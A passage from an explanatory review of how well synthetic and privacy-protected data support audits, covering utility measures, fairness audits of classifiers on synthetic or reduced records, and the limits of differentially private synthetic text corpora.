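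The result depends heavily on which features the classifier uses. In the invented log above, a classifier that uses language and dose only separately would score 0, since the column totals are the same. If it can also use the combination of the two, it scores 0.0027, which is 14.5 times the average of 0.00019 expected from a correct synthesis.

Snoke and colleagues saw the same thing in data on 8,721 people from the Scottish Health Survey. One of their syntheses drew each of the 15 columns separately, which destroyed every relationship between them. When the classifier had no interaction terms, this synthesis had a ratio of 1.30, which looks nearly perfect. Adding interaction terms raised the ratio to 18.5. A synthesis based on regressions scored 1.19 and 1.05 on the same two tests.

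Raab reports that, in practice, conclusions from real and synthetic data show no major differences until the ratio exceeds 10. Auditors should be careful with this threshold because the ratio grows with the number of records. If the invented log had 500 conversations instead of 1,000, with the same percentages, its ratio would be 7.3 and it would pass, even though the difference between Spanish and English would still be missing.

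### Specific utility and the overlap of confidence intervals

Specific utility is how closely one given analysis on synthetic data matches the same analysis on real data. The most common measure compares the two confidence intervals. Let the real interval run from lᵣ to uᵣ and the synthetic one from lₛ to uₛ. The length they share is

w = min(uᵣ, uₛ) − max(lᵣ, lₛ),

and the overlap is the average of the shares that w makes up of each interval:

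overlap = ½ × [w/(uᵣ − lᵣ) + w/(uₛ − lₛ)].

Identical intervals have an overlap of 1. If the intervals do not touch, w is negative, and the overlap falls further below 0 as the gap between them grows.

*Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (Cao and Hu, 2022) applies the measure to a survey of 5,949 high school students in New York and Chicago. Its five synthetic copies keep the students' city, age, sex, grade and race but replace eight sensitive answers, on topics such as drugs and sexuality. The 95% interval for the share of heterosexual students was 0.807 to 0.827 in the real data and 0.801 to 0.830 in the synthetic data. The real interval lies entirely inside the synthetic one, so w is the real interval's full width, 0.020. That is 100% of the real interval and 69% (0.020/0.029) of the synthetic one, and averaging the two gives an overlap of 0.845.

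Tobacco, alcohol and sexual contact had even higher overlaps, above 0.885. The overlap was 0.770 for marijuana use and only 0.310 for the use of cocaine, heroin or methamphetamine. Cao and Hu attribute the last result to the very small number of users.

The same error in a synthetic share reduces confidence-interval overlap more when the share is small. Across the single-variable tables, the synthetic shares differed from the real ones by half a percentage point on average. For a share of 82% in a sample of this size, the confidence interval is about 2 points wide, so a half-point shift leaves an overlap of 0.75. If only 2% of students had used a drug, the interval would be about 0.7 points wide, and the same shift would reduce the overlap to 0.3.

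Cao and Hu also report a raw pMSE of 0.009, which they take as a sign of high general utility because it is close to 0. But Snoke and colleagues' formula suggests that the classifier could probably tell the real and synthetic students apart better than it should have if the synthesis were correct. With this many rows, a correct synthesis would average a pMSE of 0.009 only if the classifier had more than 850 coefficients, and 13 variables with all their pairwise interactions need fewer than 350.

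### Flaws of the overlap measure

A synthetic result can be useless and still have a respectable overlap with the real one. If one interval contains the other, the overlap is at least 0.5, however wide the outer one is. Suppose the real interval for the share of dangerous recommendations is 4% to 6%, and the synthetic one is 0% to 100%. The overlap is ½ × (1 + 0.02), or 0.51, although the synthetic interval rules out no possible value. Hu and Bowen add that the overlap does not show which interval is wider. They describe an alternative that counts how often the intervals overlap and the results agree in sign and statistical significance.

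The same error also produces a lower overlap in a larger dataset. For a share of 10% in a sample of 1,000, the confidence interval is 3.7 points wide, and a synthetic error of 0.2 points leaves an overlap of 0.95. In a sample of a million, the interval is 0.12 points wide, and the same error gives an overlap of −0.7. For most audits, an error of 0.2 points would be harmless in both cases, so an auditor needs the difference between the estimates as well as the overlap.

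Evaluators often report one average or median for a regression with many coefficients. A good median can hide a poor result for the one coefficient an auditor cares about.

### When the two kinds of utility disagree

A synthetic file can do well on general utility and badly on a particular analysis, or the reverse. Snoke and colleagues found both patterns using the records of 40,857 Edinburgh households from the 1901 census. They kept the sex and age of each head of household and synthesised the other columns in three ways: with decision trees, regressions on rank-transformed numbers, and plain regressions. They then ran analyses to predict the head's working status, the head's disability and the number of rooms in the home. The table gives the pMSE ratios, where lower is better, and the median overlaps, where higher is better.

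| | Decision trees | Regression on ranks | Plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMSE ratio, tree classifier | 3.6 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| pMSE ratio, logistic classifier | 7.9 | 67.3 | 11.4 |
| Overlap, working status | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Overlap, disability | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Overlap, number of rooms | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.57 |

The trees had the best general utility by either classifier, but the worst overlap in two of the three analyses, mostly because they handled marital status badly. The rank method did very well on working status and disability, where its models were almost the same as the analyses. Its models did not represent the number of rooms closely, and the typical synthetic interval for that analysis did not overlap the real one at all.

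Plain regression produced impossible values, such as households with a negative number of lodgers. Anyone who looked at the columns would have rejected the file, yet its overlap on disability was 0.87, and it came second when ranked by the logistic classifier. Evaluators should therefore check each column before they calculate anything.

A good general utility score can also hide errors in small groups, because it is an average over all rows. Suppose the 1,000 conversations in the invented log are part of a table of 100,000, and the other 99,000 are synthesized correctly. With a classifier of about 200 coefficients, losing the link between language and dose would raise the ratio from 1 to only about 1.2, which most evaluators would call excellent.

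### What held and what failed in a large official file

*A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) provides the broadest comparison with real records. Stanley and Totty, who work at the Census Bureau, had access to the confidential data behind the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which covers about 783,000 people. They calculated more than 500 statistics, all involving earnings, on both the confidential and the synthetic data.

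For descriptive statistics, the median difference between the synthetic and the real figure was 8%. Median earnings were nearly identical, including within groups by sex, race and education, and the share of missing answers was within 0.41 percentage points of the real figure in every month. Means were less accurate because they depend on a few very high earnings that are hard to model. Measures of spread were worse. For example, the average year-to-year variation in a person's earnings was about twice as high in the synthetic data.

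In regressions, the median difference between the synthetic and real results was 24%. The two results had the same sign 79% of the time and led to the same statistical conclusion 63% of the time. Their confidence intervals overlapped in 52% of cases. Even when the synthetic data reproduced the direction of a familiar relationship, it could get the size wrong. In the real data, people with an advanced degree earned 328% more than comparable people who had not finished high school, while in the synthetic data they earned 453% more.

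When the conclusions differed, a relationship that was significant in the real data had almost always become insignificant in the synthetic data. An auditor using such a file would be more likely to miss a real disparity than to report a false one, though false reports can happen. In two regressions on who had missing earnings data, 3 of the 32 coefficients changed sign and remained significant.

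The worst results fit the principle that only modelled relationships survive. The Bureau had modelled the level of earnings in each year but not the change from one year to the next, and analyses that followed the same people over time gave poor results. Analyses that added outside information to the file also gave poor results, because the models had never included that information. An auditor would have the same problem if they matched a synthetic table of web pages with their own list of unreliable medical sites.

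Stanley and Totty consider their figures a lower bound for newer files, because the Bureau developed its method in 2003 and decision trees often do better. That is plausible for the average result, but the Edinburgh data show that trees can still spoil an individual result. The Bureau has never relied on the synthetic file alone and lets users have their final analysis run on the real records.

Smaller evaluations report better results, partly because they are easier tests. In Guo and Hu's Airbnb data, most regression coefficients had overlaps above 0.9. But the regression predicted price from the same four variables they had used to synthesise it, so a good match was almost guaranteed. The synthetic prices also missed some features among the most expensive listings, and the average number of available days differed noticeably from the real average.

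### Publishing the list of preserved relationships

Raab proposes telling users exactly which relationships a file preserves. The agency chooses a set of cross-tabulations, such as age by marital status, makes them safe to publish, and generates synthetic records from those tables alone. Raab tried this on 51,064 Edinburgh heads of household from the 1901 census, using all 55 two-way tables of 11 variables. To protect small groups, she rounded every count up to a higher multiple of 10 and subtracted 5.

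All the two-way tables had ratios below 10. So did the three-way tables, which were not built into the synthesis, though a few had ratios above 5, mostly those involving sex and age. In a regression predicting which households had servants, the average overlap was 68%, and the real and synthetic data led to the same conclusions.

The rounding hardly affects common combinations. In one table, it changed the number of employed workers from 29,709 to 29,705. But in the same table, it raised the number of employers living on private means from one to five, and the number of unemployed employers from zero to five. Raab tried protecting the tables with differential privacy instead. Even with a privacy budget of 10, divided equally among the 55 tables, this added so much noise that the synthetic data were of very little use.

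## Do fairness audits on synthetic or reduced data reach the right verdict?

An error in a fairness audit's numbers matters most when it changes the verdict on whether a model disadvantages a group and, if so, which one. Several teams have tested how often this happens by auditing a model with complete real data, repeating the audit with synthetic or reduced data, and comparing the results. They all audited small classifiers, nearly always on tables with one row per person, and never a language model. The data they replaced or reduced were often the audit set, which an auditor uses to test a finished model, rather than the training set. In the painkiller case, their results are therefore relevant to the log of conversations with parents but not to the documents in the corpus.

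### Statistical parity difference

The simplest fairness measure is the statistical parity difference (SPD), the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a particular output:

SPD = Pr(flagged | group A) − Pr(flagged | group B).

Suppose a model flags people on parole who it predicts will reoffend. In an audit set of 1,000, it flags 432 of 600 Black people (72%) and 260 of 400 White people (65%). The SPD is 0.07, or 7 percentage points, and zero would mean parity. Researchers who ignore the sign usually call the measure demographic parity. Its 95% margin of error here is

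1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/600 + 0.65 × 0.35/400) = 0.059,

so the interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. The auditor can say which group the model flags more often, but not whether the gap is trivial or large.

The SPD does not depend on whether the flags were correct. Other measures compare error rates, which requires knowing who reoffended. The average odds difference, for example, is the average of two gaps between the groups, one in the share of non-reoffenders the model flags and the other in the share of reoffenders it flags.

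### Simulated audits with three levels of access

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, ran the most thorough of these tests, on two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. Zaccour and colleagues split each dataset at random 100 times. Each time, a simulated organisation trained a classifier on 70% of the records, and a simulated auditor tested it for differences by race on the other 30%, about 7,750 people in the parole data and 66,500 in the insurance data.

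An auditor with the least access receives only a confusion matrix for each group, a table of four counts showing how many people the model flagged or cleared, rightly or wrongly. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only these tables in 2021, when it investigated an algorithm used to look for fraud in childcare allowances. An auditor with more access gets individual records along with the model's predictions, as the news organisation ProPublica did for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In the third set-up, the auditor has records but no predictions and has to train a copy of the model.

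Zaccour and colleagues first audited the complete 30% to get a 95% interval. They then degraded the data in various ways and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside that interval. Because the real disparities were small, they also made a high-disparity version of each dataset by relabelling 95% of the people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group.

The table gives the percentage of estimates inside the interval, using the SPD for parole and the average odds difference for insurance. All rows except the first are for auditors with individual records.

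| Data given to the auditor | Parole, original | Parole, high disparity | Insurance, original | Insurance, high disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy confusion matrices, ε = 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% random sample | 72 | 65 | 70 | 64 |
| 3% random sample | 24 | 18 | 23 | 20 |
| Weakest predictor missing | 93 | 12 | 61 | 51 |
| Synthetic, Gaussian copula | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic, CopulaGAN | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
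| Synthetic, CTGAN | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Synthetic, PrivBayes | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Noisy tables and small samples

The confusion matrices did well because their counts were large compared with the noise. At ε = 0.5, the noise changes each count by no more than 6 about 95% of the time. In the example of 1,000 people on parole, this would shift the share flagged in either group by a point or two, much less than the sampling error. At ε = 0.05, the noise is ten times larger and would hide a gap of 7 points. Zaccour and colleagues likewise found that the auditor needed an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 records, while 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000.

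Samples of real records were less accurate, but the accuracy criterion is strict. A 30% sample of the insurance audit set has about 20,000 people, enough to measure the SPD to within about 1.6 points, yet 29% of the SPD estimates from such samples of the original data fell outside the interval. Most of those estimates would still have led to the same conclusion.

Small samples can reverse the verdict. When the true SPD in the parole data was 7 points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 records showed the other race at a disadvantage, as did 25% of samples of 500. By the formula above, only about 1% of samples of 1,000 should reverse a gap of that size. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. Zaccour and colleagues resampled each sample many times and pooled the results of 100 splits, and both steps add variation that an auditor of one finished model wouldn't face. But reversal is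 a real risk when one group is small. If only 50 of the 1,000 people were Black, the sample would reverse a true gap of 7 points about 14% of the time.

Removing columns affects the audit only if the auditor has to run the model on the reduced records. If the developer has already attached the predictions, the SPD stays the same whatever other columns the developer deletes. Otherwise the model predicts without some of its inputs, which moved the estimates towards zero in the high-disparity data. Removing two or three of the least important columns made the insurance audit unreliable, while the parole audit became unreliable after five to seven.

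Gaps in the data can also create an apparent disparity. When Zaccour and colleagues deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records, audits of models that were close to parity overstated the difference. In their public summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), they advise people to take an audit that finds a disparity seriously even if its data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. That is reasonable if the missing values are spread evenly, but given their own result, an auditor should check this first.

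### Synthetic audit sets

The Gaussian copula records how strongly each pair of columns is correlated. CTGAN trains a neural network to produce rows that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and CopulaGAN combines the two ideas. PrivBayes builds a chain of small tables, each linking a column to a few others, and adds noise to satisfy differential privacy. Zaccour and colleagues used each of these four synthesisers to generate 100 synthetic audit sets per dataset, each with 7,500 rows for parole or 20,000 for insurance. Sets this large have little sampling error, so the failures in the table must come from the synthesis.

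Wherever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. Three of the synthesisers still gave higher figures for the high-disparity data than for the original data, but PrivBayes suggested parity every time. On the original parole data, 84% of PrivBayes's estimates of the gap in the share of reoffenders flagged fell inside the real interval, one of the best scores in the experiment. The real gap was small, so a method that always reports parity was bound to look accurate. An evaluation that includes only fair models cannot detect this fault.

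The high-disparity results are weaker evidence against synthetic data than they seem, because Zaccour and colleagues assigned race according to the model's output, which depends on many columns in combination. They do not say whether the synthesisers had that output as a column. Without it, a synthesiser would have had to learn the model's whole decision rule to reproduce the link between race and output. Real disparities often run through a few columns, such as income or job, which are easier to imitate. The original data are therefore a better test, but even there only 14% of the best synthesiser's SPD estimates fell inside the interval.

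### How a gap disappears

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, are more optimistic. They propose that auditors make a synthetic copy of real records as soon as they receive them, delete the originals, and use the copy to test any later model. Auditors would then not have to protect sensitive data for years. Yuan and Wang tested this on three public datasets: Adult, which contains US census records used to predict income; ProPublica's COMPAS data; and hospital records of people with diabetes. They generated 100 synthetic copies of each and looked for differences by sex on six fairness measures.

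They call the synthetic data a good approximation because the average difference from the real results was below 0.1 for every model. But most of the real disparities were also around 0.1 or less. The last column of this table shows the average error from reporting zero for all six measures without looking at any data. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Real demographic parity gap | Synthetic gap | Average error, six measures | Average error if always reporting zero |
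|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 17.2 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 13.1 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The synthetic data were only slightly better than no data. In the Adult census records, a 19-point gap between men and women almost disappeared, so an auditor would have cleared a model that strongly favours men. Synthetic data can also exaggerate a gap. In the COMPAS data, the difference between the sexes in the share of non-reoffenders flagged rose from 2.5 points to 8.0.

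The cause is the synthesiser, MST (maximum spanning tree). It measures how strongly each pair of columns is related and keeps the strongest links that connect all the columns without forming a loop. With 15 columns, it keeps 14 of 105 possible links. Two columns without a direct link are related only through the columns between them, and the relationship weakens with every step. If all the columns have two values and each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.5, columns two steps apart will have a correlation of 0.25 in the synthetic data and columns three steps apart will have 0.125, even if the real figure is much higher. A model that predicts income from a dozen columns depends on many of these relationships at once, so its predictions for men and women will differ less on synthetic data than on real data.

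Privacy noise is a less likely cause. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) applied MST and other synthesisers to nearly 490,000 US census survey records, in which White people outnumber Black people about ten to one. For each group, they compared every two-column table in the synthetic data with the real one, and measured the share of records that would have to move to another cell for the two to match. With MST, this was 7.9% for White men and 16.3% for Black men at ε = 1, and 7.6% and 16.0% with no privacy noise. AIM, a more flexible synthesiser that can preserve relationships among three columns, had errors of 2.9% and 8.6% at ε = 1.

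In all these cases, the results were worse for the smaller group. A synthesiser that can model only a few links tends to keep those that fit the majority, and it also has fewer records from which to estimate the minority's figures. Fitting a separate synthesiser to each group helps if the privacy budget is large. At ε = 10, it reduced MST's error for Black men from 16.1% to 7.8%. At ε = 1, it did not help them, because the noise is larger relative to a small group's counts.

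### Synthesising the predictions too

A fairness audit on synthetic records can succeed if the developer generates the records specifically for that audit. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the auditor first specifies the protected group and the number of records needed. The developer runs its model on its own data and adds the predictions as a new column. It then fits a synthesiser to the extended table and gives the auditor the generated records, so the auditor never queries the model.

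The developer sets the synthesiser to preserve four tables: group by true outcome, group by prediction, true outcome by prediction, and all three together. These are enough to compute demographic parity and the usual comparisons of error rates. The synthesiser also preserves 12 randomly chosen two-column tables, so that the records resemble the original data in other respects.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the scheme on the Adult data and on 378,816 records from Folktables, a newer collection of US census survey data. At ε = 10, the synthetic records gave estimates of demographic parity close to the true value, even with modest numbers of records. Their comparison favors the scheme, because the other auditor queried the model with imaginary people whose attributes were drawn uniformly at random, as if every age and occupation were equally common. At smaller values of ε, which protect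 privacy more, the errors grew, and the results from MST and AIM became unstable on the Folktables data.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues and Yuan and Wang both applied MST to the Adult data and looked for a gap between men and women. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' synthetic data preserved the gap, while Yuan and Wang's lost nearly all of it. Yuan and Wang used a smaller privacy budget, but Andrey and colleagues' results suggest that this explains little. The important difference is that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues included the model's prediction in the table and set the synthesiser to preserve its link with sex. Yuan and Wang could not have done that, because their synthetic data was meant for models that did not exist yet. They could have preserved the link between sex and actual income instead, and they report that adding this link made the results more accurate.

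Another, simpler explanation for the scheme's success is that the three-way table of group, outcome and prediction contains the same information as a confusion matrix for each group, which Zaccour and colleagues found that developers can release accurately with modest noise. The synthetic records add nothing to those counts for the question agreed in advance. They may well mislead an auditor who later asks a different question, such as whether the model disadvantages mainly women over 60, because the developer did not tell the synthesiser to preserve the combination of sex, age and prediction.

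Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested an option without synthesis, called randomised response. The developer keeps each value in a two-valued column with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 73%. The auditor knows p and can correct for the flips. If 45% of the released records carry a flag, the real share is (0.45 − 0.27)/(0.73 − 0.27), or about 39%. The estimates approached the truth more slowly than those from synthetic data, but they behaved more predictably as the privacy budget changed. At ε = 10, the developer would flip only about one value in 22,000, so the auditor would practically be reading the real records.

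### Borrowed populations

An auditor who can query the model but has no data from the developer might test it on similar people from elsewhere. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model to predict the incomes of Californians, then measured its demographic parity between men and women using people from each of the other US states. The true gap in California was 0.01, but estimates from the other states were off by about 0.13 on average. If the auditor tolerated a gap of up to 0.2, data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, would have led to the wrong verdict.

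They derive that tolerance from the "80% rule", under which each group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tolerance matches the rule only loosely. If a model approves 10% of men and 5% of women, the difference is only 0.05, but the women's rate is half the men's, which fails the rule.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the error can be as large as the distance between the two populations. In their construction, a model treats everyone equally except people with a certain attribute, whom it judges only by their protected group. If none of the developer's users have the attribute but 10% of the borrowed population does, the auditor will measure a 10-point gap that affects no real user.

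In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) had more success by borrowing only the missing information from another dataset. A bank's records may include savings, occupation and loan outcome but not race, while census data include occupation and race. Their method links the two through occupation, giving each synthetic applicant a race drawn at random from the census figures for that occupation. To simulate the separate sources, they split three complete datasets in two, then tested classifiers on the joined records. In the Adult data, the best versions of the method reproduced the average odds difference to within 0.003 for race and 0.010 for sex.

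The method assumes that, within an occupation, race has no connection with savings or anything else in the bank's records. If Black nurses have less in savings than White nurses, the joined data will omit the difference, along with any disparity that the model creates by using savings. In one of the Adult tests, the shared column was family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife", so it reveals the sex of most married people. Few real audits will have a shared column that reveals so much. But in these tests, the joined data preserved almost all of the bank-side relationships, which is probably why it usually beat CTGAN. CTGAN reproduced the link between race and income much less accurately, even though it learned from the complete table.

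### Very small groups

A synthetic test set may be a better choice than a real one when few real cases are available. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, using models that detect COVID-19 in chest scans. They measured the models' accuracy for groups defined by age and sex on a small real test set and a large synthetic one, and compared both with results from a large real set. They scored accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, the average error was 0.081 with the synthetic images and 0.183 with the real ones. For larger groups, the real images had the lower average error, at 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the synthetic ones.

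The threshold of 1,500 images is less demanding than it sounds. The small set had 16,761 images from only 187 patients, so 1,500 images come from about 17 people, and images of the same person resemble each other. The comparison also favours the synthetic images, because at least 46,000 of the 71,037 images in the large real set came from the data Ibrahim and colleagues used to train their image generator. A developer with that much real data could give the auditor more of it, especially from the smallest groups. If privacy prevents this, the synthetic images could help an auditor decide which groups to examine first, because they gave the same ranking of groups by accuracy as the large real set, and the small real set did not.

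### Auditing a retrained copy

An auditor who has records but neither predictions nor access to the model can train a copy and audit that instead. The auditor has to know the type of model and the settings the developer used. In 2023 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, replicated a welfare agency's fraud-detection model and tested it on invented typical cases.

Zaccour and colleagues found that a copy gave about as reliable an SPD as the original model when both were tested on the same number of records. But their auditor used 70% of the records to train the copy, which left only 30% for testing. For nine in ten estimates to fall inside the real interval, the auditor needs to test the copy on about 80% as many records as the full audit set contained. The auditor would therefore have to start with about 2.7 times as many records as that set (0.8/0.3), which is close to Zaccour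 and colleagues' own estimate for the parole data.

Copies were also more sensitive to flaws in the records. When 1% of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important columns were missing, 72% of the original model's estimates still fell inside the interval, but only 25% of the copies' estimates did.

Training the copy on a synthetic replica adds another source of error, because the auditor measures the fairness of a model that learned from different data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained classifiers on differentially private synthetic versions of four datasets and tested them on real records. The synthetic training data could make the classifiers both less accurate and less fair than those trained on real data. The size of the effect depends heavily on the synthesiser. In Andrey and colleagues' census data, training on AIM's records instead of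 real ones lowered a classifier's AUC by about 0.01, while training on MST's lowered it by 0.09, even without privacy noise. With AIM at ε = 1, AUC fell by 0.012 for White men and 0.020 for Black men. An auditor could easily mistake such a difference for bias in the developer's model.

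## Can a synthetic replica of a text corpus stand in for the original?

A developer making a synthetic table can list its columns and decide which relationships to preserve, but nobody can list in advance every feature of a text that an auditor might ask about. A forum post about a feverish child, for example, has a topic, a tone, a drug, a dose and perhaps a name. Developers therefore have a language model write the synthetic text, and the methods differ mainly in how the private documents influence what it writes.

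### Three ways to make synthetic text

The simplest method is to have a language model paraphrase the documents one at a time, so that each has a counterpart in the replica. The replica keeps the topics and most of the facts, even facts that occur in only one document. It loses the exact wording and most exact duplicates, because a model that paraphrases the same leaflet twice will usually write two different texts. Paraphrasing also gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. If a post names a child's doctor, a faithful paraphrase will too, unless the developer removes names first.

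A developer who wants a privacy guarantee can fine-tune a generator with differential privacy. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on the private documents. For each document in a batch, the software calculates the gradient, which is the change to the weights that would make the document more probable. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single document has much influence. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise before changing the weights. The finished model can write any number of documents without using up more of the privacy budget, because its weights already satisfy the guarantee. In their survey *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) rate this method best for text quality if the developer has enough private data and computing power.

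Private evolution involves no training. A model that has never seen the private documents writes thousands of candidate texts. Software converts the candidates and the private documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It counts how many private documents are closest to each candidate, then adds noise to the counts. The model writes variations on the candidates with the highest counts, and the process repeats for several rounds.

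Both private methods produce a new collection with no counterparts to individual documents, so an auditor cannot use it to count how many copies of a text the corpus held. Rare documents also tend to disappear, sometimes by design. In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) sort the embeddings into small regions and discard every region with too few documents. They publish a noisy average of the embeddings in each remaining region, and a model turns the averages back into text. Differential privacy alone would allow a synthetic text to resemble somebody's unusual document, and Bao and colleagues designed their method to make this unlikely. That is a sensible way to protect a person's medical history, but it would also remove a handful of posts that state a dangerous dose if few other posts resembled them.

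### Topics and style survive better than facts

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a private replica keeps facts that many documents repeat, as one might expect, since no single person's privacy depends on them. It used two corpora of about 200,000 documents each, one describing invented creatures in the style of Pokémon and the other made up of news articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not already know the facts. Liu and colleagues made replicas of each corpus by fine-tuning a generator with and without privacy, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on each replica. They asked each trained model questions whose answers appeared in about 200 documents (creatures) or at least 200 (news). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model with 4 billion weights.

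| Text used for training | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real corpus | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Replica without privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Replica, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Replica, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

When the replicas were made without a privacy guarantee, the model learned nearly as much from them as it could have from the originals. At ε = 10, already a very weak guarantee, it learned almost nothing, and on news it did worse than with no training at all. Private evolution also failed. A smaller model answered 1.0% of the questions correctly before training on that method's replica of the creature corpus, and 0.2% after. Private evolution can only select among texts its generator can write, and the generator had not been trained on any text about the creatures.

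Yet the private replicas looked much like the originals. Liu and colleagues measured the resemblance with MAUVE, which compares the embeddings of two collections and has a maximum score of 1. For the creature corpus, the score fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10. They conclude that the private generators preserved style, topics and document structure but not the specific facts. The title of *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) suggests that the language itself may suffer as well. That paper examines the linguistic properties of such text directly, whereas earlier work had only trained classifiers on it.

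Liu and colleagues suspect that shortening the gradients causes the loss. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce long gradients, which the software's limit shortens the most. Doses in forum posts are numbers of this kind, so a private replica of the corpus in the painkiller case might contain about the right share of posts on children's fevers, but with doses that came from the generator's general knowledge. The auditor could read thousands of posts that recommend the correct dose and wrongly conclude that the corpus was safe.

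The experiment tests only indirectly what an auditor would find, because a search could turn up a fact that appears in a replica too rarely for a model to learn. But Liu and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy directly on the real documents, and these did only slightly better than those trained on replicas. The generator seems never to have learned most of the facts, and if so, a search of its output would not find them either. More repetition helps somewhat. In the news corpus, models trained on private replicas began to do better than untrained ones once about 600 articles supported an answer.

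### What privacy forbids

For a single document, the loss is unavoidable. Suppose that an auditor wants to use a differentially private replica to decide whether the corpus contained a particular forum post. Whatever test the auditor applies, there is some set S of possible replicas that would lead to the answer "yes". Let D be the corpus without the post, D′ the corpus with it, and M the procedure that makes the replica. The false-positive rate is the chance of a "yes" when the post is absent, Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The power of the test is the chance of a "yes" when the post is present, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The definition of differential privacy applies to every set of outputs, including S, so

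power ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the power is at most 13.6%. An auditor who ignored the replica and answered "yes" at random 5% of the time would have a power of 5%, so the replica adds very little. No cleverer test can exceed this limit, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the test works. (Methods for text usually satisfy a slightly weaker definition, which adds a tiny constant δ to the right-hand side. For a corpus the size of those in *ContinuousBench*, δ was about 0.0000015, too small to matter here.)

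For k documents, one can add them to the corpus one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. The factors multiply, which gives

power ≤ e^(kε) × false-positive rate.

At ε = 1 and 5% false positives, the limit on power is 37% for two documents. For three, the formula gives just over 100%, so it no longer limits the power. Applying the definition to the replicas that lead to a "no" still caps the power at 95% for three documents, but few auditors would need more than that. Privacy at this budget would therefore not stop an auditor from detecting the 40 posts with the dangerous dose, let alone the 250 poisoned documents of the earlier example.

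But nothing requires the generator to reproduce facts from the corpus. At ε = 10, the differential privacy inequalities would permit an almost perfect test of whether the corpus contained a single document, yet the replicas in *ContinuousBench* lost most facts that appeared in 200 documents. They lost them because the method has to spread its privacy budget over everything in the corpus. If the developer instead spent a budget of 10 on one count of the documents that contain a given fact, the noise would change the answer by less than 1 almost every time. An auditor who knows which fact to look for should therefore ask for the count.

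The result also depends on what the developer counts as one record. To protect people who post often, the developer might count all of a user's posts as one record, and the inequality for a single record would then cover all of them together. If one user had written all 40 posts with the dangerous dose, any test for those posts at ε = 1 would again have at most 13.6% power. The same protection would hide an attacker who had planted every poisoned document from a single account.

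### Leaks from synthetic text

A replica that reveals private documents loses its purpose, since the developer could have shared a real sample instead. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that many people wrongly believe synthetic data is inherently private. Generative models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them, sometimes as near-copies of whole records.

Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that searching a replica for rare strings from the original, such as one person's phone number, overstates how much personal information the replica discloses. A generator that has learned what phone numbers look like will sometimes produce a real one by accident. They call such a match a phantom disclosure, because it would have been just as likely if the person's data had never been used to make the replica. In a collection of financial texts, 271 of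 763 matches with personal information were phantoms.

Amin and colleagues test for leaks by splitting the private documents at random, making the replica from one part only, and searching it for rare strings from both. Suppose the parts are equally large and the search finds 100 matches, each from a different person, with 60 from the part used for the replica and 40 from the other. If the generator had copied nothing, each match would be equally likely to come from either part, and 60 or more would come from the part used for the replica only about 3% of the time. The result would therefore be fairly good evidence of a leak. Amin and colleagues use the same counts to test whether the matches are consistent with a claimed ε. They also look for long copied passages and for synthetic texts that paraphrase an unusual document.

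The test works for any method of generation because it needs no access to the generator. But it needs the private documents, so an outside auditor who has only the replica can't run it. It can show that a replica leaks, but it can't rule leakage out. Older methods, which Amin and colleagues review, require more preparation. The tester invents records called canaries, plants some of them in the private data, then tries to tell from the synthetic text which ones were planted.

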